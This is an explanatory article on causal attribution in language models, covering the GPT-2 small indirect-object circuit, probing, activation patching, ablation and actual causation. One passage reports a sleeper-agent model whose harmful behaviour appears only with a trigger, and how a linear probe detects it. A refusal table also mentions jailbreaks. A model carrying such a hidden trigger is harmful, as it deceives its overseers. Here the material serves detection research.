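# Which internal features cause a language model's outputs, and how the answer depends on the level of description

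## Parts of a language model and levels of description

A large language model is a neural network that uses the text so far to predict what comes next. Causal attribution means trying to identify which parts inside the network produced a given output. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what trained networks do in terms of their internal computations. Researchers attribute outputs to parts ranging from single learned numbers to concepts with everyday names, and their explanation of the same output can depend on which kind of part they choose.

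In a much-studied example, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and favours "Mary" as the next word. There are several ways to explain this. One explanation is that certain weights, the numbers set by training, have the values they have. Another is that two attention heads, which are components of the model, copied the name from the start of the sentence. A third cites an internal feature that stands for a person's name, and a fourth cites a rule the network follows, which is to give the name that occurs only once. In everyday language, people would say that the model understood who was getting the drink. These explanations all sound true, but whether they can all be true together depends on what the parts of the model are and what people mean by saying that two explanations are at different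 levels.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network looks up a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small, and that list is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer reads from it and adds a result back. If h(0) is the starting value, and a(k) and m(k) are what the two halves of layer k add, then after layer n the stream holds

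h(n) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(n) + m(n).

The final value is therefore a sum of contributions, each with a known origin. Attribution is still hard because each later contribution depends on the earlier ones.

Attention heads produce a(k), the first half of a layer. A head moves information between positions. It computes how much to attend to each earlier token, reads information from the stream at those positions, and writes it into the stream at the current position. One set of weights determines where a head attends, and another determines what it copies. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

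The second half, m(k), comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to write back to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. A neuron is a natural unit to study because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The 768 entries of the residual stream are not natural units in this sense, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically.

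After training, a model's weights are the same for every input. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes for a particular input. Attribution therefore can't rely on the weights alone to explain why the model wrote "Mary" here and "John" somewhere else, since the weights were the same both times.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The network converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

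### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) turned the Mary sentence into a standard test called indirect object identification. The first clause names two people, the second names one of them again as the giver, and the model has to supply the other name. The test sentences come from 15 templates filled in with random names, places and objects.

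Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference ignores those words, so an attribution based on it explains why the model ranked Mary above John, but not why it predicted a name at all. Scores also vary with the prompts and the marking. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.

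Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small solves the task in three steps. It finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. They matched these steps to groups of attention heads by intervention, which means setting internal quantities to chosen values and running the rest of the network. At the second "John", one group of heads attends to the first "John" and signals a repetition. At the end of the sentence, another group uses this signal to shift attention away from John. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, the "name movers", then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output. These heads also copy names other than Mary. When they fed names through the heads' weights, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

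The rule gives no answer when both names occur twice, because it discards every repeated name. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this case by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses. The average logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, which is still a preference of about 89% for Mary when only the two names count. With a third mention of Mary, the difference was 1.23 in her favour, although a rule that suppresses the most repeated name would have favoured John. Wang and colleagues had earlier tried a similar change, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of sentences. When they added an extra mention of John in the same place instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the errors came from repeating Mary and not from the longer text. The network therefore does depend on detecting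 repetition, but the three steps don't fully describe what it does.

### Features, directions and circuits

The architecture specifies a model's heads and neurons, but researchers have to find its features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this token is a person's name". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers also use the word for the thing inside the network that represents the property. It recommends the philosophers' terms "content" for the property and "vehicle" for the thing that represents it. Only the vehicle can causally affect other parts of the network, but the content explains why those effects make sense.

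Even the content half is hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything useful that a network discovers and people have no concept for. The third, which the paper adopts as a working definition, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This is slightly circular, as the paper notes. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), requires a feature both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it. On that definition, a pattern that merely accompanies names is not a feature of names. Without the causal requirement, researchers can find a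 feature first and test afterwards whether it has any effect.

The usual guess about vehicles is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum of directions,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where each φ is a direction and each α says how strongly its feature is present in this input. In the strong version all concepts work this way, in the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, because simple linear readouts recover many concepts and adding a direction often shifts behaviour as expected. They also list representations that are not linear, and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

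A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing features this way causes interference, because an active feature makes its neighbours appear slightly active too. Superposition would explain why single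 neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, but whether it is the right explanation is still disputed.

A circuit is a subset of units and their connections that researchers propose carries out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary sentence consists of 26 whole attention heads. They note that earlier work on circuits used features, which are finer units. Two circuits for the same behaviour can therefore look quite different without contradicting each other.

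### Three meanings of "level"

One meaning of "level" is grain, or how finely one divides the network. Weights make up heads, and heads make up layers. Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where a neuron's firing is a step in one mechanism and is itself produced by another, the opening and closing of ion channels. They reject the search for one true decomposition and would judge each by how well it helps people understand, predict and intervene for the purpose at hand, a test that a decomposition can fail. Not all units fit into a single order from small to large, because a direction in the residual stream spans many components and is neither part of any one head nor a collection of heads.

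In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr used "level" differently, to mean a kind of question about a system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates his three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal digits and carry when a column exceeds nine, or it might use binary. The implementational level concerns the gears or silicon that perform the steps. For the Mary sentence, the computational description is that the model supplies the recipient's name. The three-step rule is an algorithm for doing so, and the 26 heads implement it.

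Each of Marr's levels supports its own explanations. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, give a computational one. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. The likely reason is that it was trained to predict text, and "30" is more common in text. This explanation doesn't require looking inside the network. At the implementation level, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a complete trace of the network's arithmetic on an input is always available. Such a trace amounts to a proof that the input yields the output, but it gives almost no insight into why.

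Marr's levels are easy to confuse with grain. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) treats neurons, circuits and modules as alternative grains within the implementational level. Moving from neurons to heads gives a coarser description of the machinery but does not yet describe the algorithm. The boundaries between Marr's levels are also not sharp. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, can have different circuits and still share one abstract procedure. It attributes much earlier disagreement to comparisons that never specified a level. Yet it calls the shared procedure an algorithm while assigning it to Marr's computational level.

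People also call a description higher-level when it uses the vocabulary of beliefs and aims. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether that vocabulary is useful. In each of three domains, including kidney disease screening, they asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases. They used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for each case, its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked those remaining answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The test uses only outputs, so a belief in this sense is a good summary of behaviour, and the test can't identify which internal part, if any, carries it.

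There is some internal evidence that GPT-2 small grasped who received the drink. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with their passive forms and with versions that swap the two people. In GPT-2 small and three other models, the overall similarity of the internal representations reflected grammatical form rather than who did what, but some attention heads did track the roles. This evidence is indirect because the sentences have no recipient. The three-step rule also does not use the verb, so a network could get "Mary" right without representing giving at all.

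Claims about causes in language models draw on these meanings in different ways:

| Kind of claim | Example | Meaning of "level" |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking parts | One head contributes more to "Mary" than another | Grain, the same for both parts |
| Choosing the unit | A direction carries the name, and no single neuron does | Grain |
| Finding an algorithm | The network carries out the three-step rule | Marr's algorithmic level, matched to the implementation |
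| Steering | Adding a direction makes the model refuse requests | Grain; beliefs and aims only if the conclusion mentions what the model wants |
| Naming a concept | The model agreed because it took the user for an expert | Beliefs and aims, often tied to a direction |
| Competition between causes | The rule produced "Mary", so the heads did not | Any of the three, sometimes mixed |

The competition example mixes two of them. A layer contains its heads, so one can ask how much of the layer's effect runs through each head. If the three-step rule correctly describes the network, the heads carry it out rather than being parts of it. It would then make no sense to divide the credit between the rule and the heads, just as it would make no sense to divide the credit for a cash register's total between its gears and the addition procedure they carry out.

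## What it means for an internal part to cause an output

Researchers who say that attention head 9.9 caused GPT-2 small to favour "Mary" usually mean that the output would have been different if the head's activation had been different. This idea of causation goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of interpretability research on this definition and on later work that measures how much an effect changes, not only whether it happens.

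Neural networks suit the definition unusually well. Historians can't rerun a war with one decision changed, but anyone who has a model's weights can rerun a prompt with one activation changed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(V = v′) for an intervention that sets V to the value v′, overriding its usual causes. If m is some measure of the output, such as the logit difference, then the effect of a unit V on input x is

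effect of V = m(x) − m(x, do(V = v′)).

The formula leaves open what the alternative value v′ should be, and different choices can give very different effects for the same unit.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, and evidence from a lower rung can't settle a question on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to refusal, meaning a model's declining to answer a harmful request:

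| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | One can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal, or the model represents refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
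| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

Association means that p(y | h) differs from p(y), where y is whether the model refuses and h is the layer's activation. An intervention compares p(y | do(h = h̃)) with p(y), where h̃ is the value the experimenter chooses. Association and the effect of an intervention can differ when something earlier in the network affects both h and y. Suppose an early layer detects a violent word, which produces a distinctive pattern in layer 12 and also triggers refusal by another route. The pattern would then predict refusal very well, but changing it would not affect whether the model refuses.

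The boundary between intervention and counterfactual is more open to dispute. To evaluate a counterfactual, Pearl infers the background conditions from what actually happened, changes one quantity, and works out the result with the background held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching experiments carry out only the second step, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are actually interventional. This seems too strict for claims about raw activations. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", one can rerun the prompt and replace its layer 5 activations with those from "The Colosseum is in". The prompt and weights are known exactly, so there is no hidden background to infer as long as one looks at the logits and not at a randomly sampled word. The rerun therefore shows what the model would have output with those activations. The argument is stronger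 for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have written had it not recognised a request as harmful. To test such a claim, one must first establish which activations carry the concept and which others should stay fixed.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of 185 claims, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. A typical case was a patching experiment described as finding "the" circuit. Language models did most of the classification and agreed with one another only moderately. The share fell to 47% when the researchers excluded claims that rested only on conventional phrasing. These figures concern wording and don't show that the findings were wrong.

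### Why decoding information does not show that the model uses it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. If a probe on layer 12 predicts the sentiment of new sentences with 92% accuracy, then sentiment is decodable from layer 12. This is evidence on the association rung, and Barez and colleagues give several reasons why it doesn't show that the model uses sentiment at that layer. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with sentiment. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it. A sufficiently flexible probe can also compute the property itself or fit noise.

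Control tasks test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its flexibility. Researchers give the inputs random labels, train the same kind of probe on them, and subtract that probe's accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A probe that scores 92% on sentiment and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of only 7 points, so most of its success may reflect its capacity to fit labels. Even high selectivity shows only that the information is present.

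To test for use, one has to intervene. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the information that the probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If h is the activation and w is the direction that the probe reads, the edited activation is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which leaves nothing along w. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), for example, h̃ is (0, 4). In 2021 Elazar and colleagues used this method on the language model BERT and found that how well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the model's performance depended on it.

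A negative result from amnesic probing is hard to interpret. The model may hold a second copy of the information, or reach the same answer in another way. The removal may also be incomplete, or damage other information that lies along the same direction. Researchers can instead copy only the part of the activation along w from an input that has the property into one that lacks it. If the output then shifts towards the property, the model can use the information in that form.

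Probes remain useful for detection. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a "sleeper agent" model had a harmful behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024. A simple linear detector gave triggered prompts higher scores than normal ones in over 99% of comparisons. For this purpose, the direction that the detector reads only has to be associated with the harmful behaviour, whether or not it helps to cause it.

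Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write in an earlier version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that doubts about probing probably encouraged researchers to look for causal methods. They credit a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues with popularising this shift. That study used causal mediation analysis, a technique from statistics, to score individual neurons and attention heads by their causal effects.

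### Activation patching in both directions

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. For example, if a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure, then blood pressure is a mediator. In a language model, the cause is a change to the prompt, and the mediator is an internal unit such as an attention head.

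The experiment starts with a clean prompt, such as the Mary sentence, and a corrupted prompt that replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right continuation becomes "John". The measure on both prompts is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If this difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the total effect of changing the prompt is 6.

The experimenter runs both prompts and saves the activations, and can then patch in either direction. Noising means running the clean prompt again, overwriting one head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt, and letting the later layers recompute. Denoising means running the corrupted prompt and inserting the head's clean output. With x for the clean prompt, x′ for the corrupted one and M for the head, write Y(x, M(x′)) for the logit difference when the head's value comes from x′ and everything else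 starts from x. The two effects are

noising effect = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

denoising effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′).

Suppose that noising lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, and that denoising raises it from −2 to 0. The four runs are then:

| | Head's output is clean | Head's output is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the run starts from the clean prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Rest of the run starts from the corrupted prompt | 0 | −2 |

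Noising compares the two runs in the top row and gives an effect of 3, or 50% of the gap. Denoising compares the two runs in the bottom row and gives 2, or 33%. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. These names can confuse readers, because Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the one the paper calls pure.

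Both percentages are correct, and they differ because they measure the head against different backgrounds. The difference between them is the interaction:

interaction = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′) = 4 − 0 − 1 − 2 = 1.

The prompt also has an effect that bypasses the head. Changing everything else from corrupted to clean, while keeping the head at its corrupted value, raises the logit difference from −2 to 1, a pure direct effect of 3. The total effect of 6 is therefore 2 from the head alone, 3 from everything else alone, and 1 that appears only when both are clean. Noising includes the last 1 in the head's effect, and denoising doesn't. No further fact determines which method gives the head's true share.

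Interactions arise because the residual stream carries information past every head, and later layers combine it with the head's output in nonlinear ways. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the head's output between the prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and H̄ is the average curvature of the output measure with respect to the stream. If the later layers simply added up their inputs with fixed weights, the curvature would be zero and the two directions of patching would agree. They also tend to agree when the prompts are very similar, because both changes are then small.

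In practice, the interaction can be larger than the effect being measured. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted version had three unrelated names. Head 9.9 had a denoising effect of 2.575 but a noising effect of only 0.294. It ranked first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Nine earlier heads, which help detect the repeated name, had denoising effects close to zero, but all nine ranked in the top 26 by noising. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

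### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, interpret noising as a test of whether a unit is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They explain the difference with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks it, so noising finds both. Restoring only one doesn't restore the output, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds neither. If either one is enough (an OR gate), denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Backup components, which take over when another component fails, can produce this OR pattern.

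Most results do not justify terms as strict as "necessary" and "sufficient". In the worked example, the model still prefers Mary after noising, by odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the head is not necessary for the preference. After denoising, the model gives the two names equal probability, so the head is not sufficient for the preference either. The experiment shows that the head contributes to the size of the preference in both directions. A unit can also pass the test of sufficiency without performing much of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head that brings the two words together and a later neuron that recognises the pair. Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, because the neuron's clean value already contains the result of the head's computation.

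The same tests apply to whole circuits. A circuit is necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside it takes corrupted values. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically account for 60 to 80% of a behaviour.

The effects of separate units also can't simply be added. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit with corrupted ones, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model choose the right name while the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs were corrupted.

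A head's measured effect may not hold after something else in the network changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching one head at a time generally can't reveal this problem. If head A feeds head B, patching A lets B recompute, and patching B leaves A at its clean value. The experiment therefore never tests states in which A has changed and B has a value other than the one it would compute from the changed A. Two accounts of the network that differ only in those states will fit the data equally well.

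To test the missing combinations, they changed one of the earlier heads that shift attention away from John and measured whether this altered the effect of a name mover's output on the logit difference. In the median run the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes. They treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was unresolved. It doesn't conflict with the large interaction between head 9.9 and everything that bypassed it, because stability when one particular earlier head changes is little evidence of what would happen if many parts changed together.

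### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Patching needs a second prompt, but some kinds of ablation don't. Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on another input, usually one chosen at random.

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on nearly every input. Zero ablation may have a large effect, because training has adapted the later layers to a constant 5. Mean ablation will have almost no effect, because the neuron's mean is also about 5. The network works badly without the neuron, but the neuron doesn't help explain why the model wrote "Mary" on this prompt and "John" on another. Mueller and colleagues consider mean ablation more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation and may be a value the network never normally encounters.

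An average can also be unnatural. If a unit has the value 3 for Mary and −3 for John, its mean of 0 corresponds to neither name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' original knockouts of the Mary circuit used averages that no single input produces. Resample ablation always inserts a value that some real input produced. A single draw may bring in misleading information, so researchers average the results over many draws. This generally gives a different result from mean ablation, which computes the output at the average value instead of averaging the outputs over many values. Resampling can still create an unnatural combination, with one unit's value from one prompt and the rest from another.

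Ablation and patching with a chosen contrast also find different units. According to Mueller and colleagues, ablation finds many of the units that a task needs, along with others that reveal little about it. Removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make a model less likely to choose "is" over "are" after "dog", but this doesn't explain how the model handles grammar in general. Patching with a contrast between singular and plural would isolate units that respond to grammatical number but miss any that the task needs equally for both. Other researchers have corrupted the input with random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results depend heavily on the amount of noise, because with slightly less the model can sometimes still give the right answer.

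### Direct and total effects

When an experimenter patches a head, every later part of the network can change in response, so the resulting change in the output is the head's total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) distinguishes this from a direct effect using a small diagram in which A affects B both directly and through C. Intervening on A gives the total effect, while changing only the value that passes directly from A to B gives the direct effect. For example, if C = A and B = 2A + 3C, then raising A by 1 raises B by 5, of which 2 is direct and 3 goes through C.

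Path patching applies this idea to a transformer. To measure how one head affects the output through one later head, the experimenter takes the later head's clean input, subtracts the earlier head's clean contribution, and adds its corrupted contribution. This works because the residual stream is a sum. The experimenter then computes the later head's output from the modified input, inserts it into the clean run, and measures the change in the logit difference. Heads between the two keep their clean values, so they can't pass the change along.

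Path patching can distinguish mechanisms that look identical in ordinary patching. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a case in which component A affects the output only through component B with one in which A affects the output directly and B boosts or dampens the signal. Patching only the direct path from A to the output has no effect in the first case and some effect in the second. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards through GPT-2 small, from the name movers to the heads that influence where the name movers attend. The number of tests grows quickly (GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers), which is one reason researchers often estimate effects from gradients instead of measuring each one.

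Whether an effect is direct depends on which part of the system is the cause and which units the researcher has listed. In the worked example, the pure direct effect of 3 was an effect of the prompt that bypassed the head. A head's own direct effect is an effect of the head that bypasses later units. A path that skips every later attention head may still run through several MLPs. The effect along this path is direct if the description includes only heads, but part of it becomes indirect if the description also includes MLPs, even though the network is the same.

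### Contrasts, metrics and prompts

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment can find, because units that behave the same way on both prompts will show no effect. A contrast between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal how a model tells the two politicians apart. It can't reveal the parts that make the answer a country, since both answers are countries. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the indirect object task, and for the Mary sentence they work out as follows:

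| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes from "Mary, John … John" | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob … Bob | The names, but not the pattern | Where the network carries the names |
| Mary, John … Mary | Who receives the drink, and where that name stands | The recipient's identity and position |
| John, Mary … Mary | Who receives the drink, but not where that name stands | The recipient's identity only |
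| Alice, Bob … Charlie | All the names, and no name occurs twice | Everything specific to the task, including the detection of repetition |

Whether a head appears to matter can depend on which corrupted prompt is used. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used noising to rank 144 heads. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, head 5.5, which helps to detect repetition, ranked second. When the corruption swapped the names but kept a repeated name in the sentence, the head ranked outside the top 26. Both prompts then contained a repetition, so there was much less difference for patching to trace.

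The measured effect also depends on the output metric. With two candidate names, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of Mary from 50% to 88%, but from 99% to only 99.9%, so a probability metric would give the same contribution very different scores. Accuracy would show no effect from noising the head in the worked example, because the model still ranks Mary first. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for these reasons. However, a corrupted run usually favours the wrong name, and any patch that damages the model indiscriminately will weaken that preference and so raise the logit difference. Such damage could produce the rise from −2 to 0 in the worked example. To rule this out, one would have to check whether the logit for Mary rose or the logit for John merely fell.

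Finally, most published effects are averages over a set of prompts, so they don't show how the model behaves on prompts outside that set. The effect can also vary widely within the set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads in the Mary circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the size of the average effect. An average over 1,000 prompts can still be precise, but it may be a poor guide to which heads made the model write "Mary" on any one prompt.

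## Redundant causes and degrees of responsibility

Removing a part and checking whether the output changes is a poor test of causation when another part would produce the same output in its absence. Philosophers illustrate this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown. By the removal test, which lawyers call the but-for test, Suzy's throw was not a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle.

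Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has inherited this problem from the counterfactual theory of causation. For example, noising identifies neither input as a cause in the previous section's OR gate.

### How two causes can combine

Suzy and Billy are a case of preemption, in which one cause acts and thereby keeps a second one from taking effect. In overdetermination, both causes take effect and either would have been enough, as when two rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. In joint necessity, the outcome needs both. For two parts of a network, A and B, the cases look like this:

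| Structure | Remove A | Remove both | Remove A, but hold B at the value it actually had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity (AND) | Output lost | Output lost | Output lost |
| Overdetermination (OR) | Output kept | Output lost | Output kept |
| Preemption (A is the primary, B its backup) | Output kept | Output lost | Output lost |

Removing A alone and then removing both parts together can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. The test in the last column can, because a backup was inactive in the actual run, and keeping it inactive while A is removed prevents it from taking over.

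The same two parts can fit different rows depending on how one defines the outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are necessary. If it takes 50, either is enough. If it takes 80, only removing the first company saves the fish. The contributions of attention heads also add together, so two heads could both be necessary for a logit difference of 3 but redundant for ranking Mary above John.

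Another difficulty is that A may cause B and B may cause C without A causing C. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder, and survival depended on ducking, but survival didn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had stayed where it was. The same pattern can occur in a network. If unit b copies unit a, and the output is b − a, then b depends on a and the output depends on b, but changing a has no effect on the output.

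Dependence carries through a chain from A to B to C if A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to C runs through B. Mueller considers this unlikely for single neurons or heads, because each layer has many of them and information can take many routes. The whole residual stream could serve as such a bottleneck, but it is usually too coarse to interpret.

A circuit-finding method that keeps only the parts with an effect on the final output can miss the steps that built an intermediate result. An earlier study of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain leading up to it, from features for particular numbers, to features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.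 Mueller also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts used rather than how the model counts. However, keeping every local dependency would make the circuit too large to understand.

### A definition of actual causation

Actual causation is the causation of one particular event, such as this bottle shattering or this model writing "Mary". Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define it using variables and equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. A neural network already has this form. In Halpern's 2015 version, known as the modified definition, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

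1. X actually had the values x, and φ actually happened.
2. There are alternative values x′ and a set of other variables W such that φ fails under do(X = x′, W = w), where w is the values that W actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The variables in W are the witnesses. If condition 2 holds with no witnesses, X is an ordinary but-for cause. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant additions. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping it and sneezing does not count as another cause.

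To get the right answer for Suzy, the causal model needs variables for whether each rock hits the bottle as well as whether each child throws. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. His rock never actually hit the bottle. If one holds that fixed and takes away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it whichever variables one holds fixed.

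The same reasoning applies to a network with a primary unit p, a backup b that fires only if the primary is silent, an input signal s, and an output y:

p = s,  b = max(0, s − p),  y = p + b.

Suppose that s = 1 and that the outcome of interest is y being at least 1.

| Intervention | p | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Silence the primary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Silence the backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
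| Silence the primary and hold the backup at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either unit alone has no effect, but the primary meets condition 2 with the backup as a witness, so it is an actual cause. The backup's silence is not a cause of this outcome, because making the backup fire would only raise y. The silence would be a cause of y being exactly 1, so one has to specify the outcome before asking what caused it.

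The two earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, also allowed W to take values it never had, subject to extra restrictions. All three versions accept every but-for cause, but they treat redundancy differently. If lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest, the earlier versions count each one as a cause. The modified definition counts only the two together as a cause, and each one as part of that cause. Halpern claims that the modified definition is simpler and handles the standard examples well, but he doesn't claim to have proved any version right.

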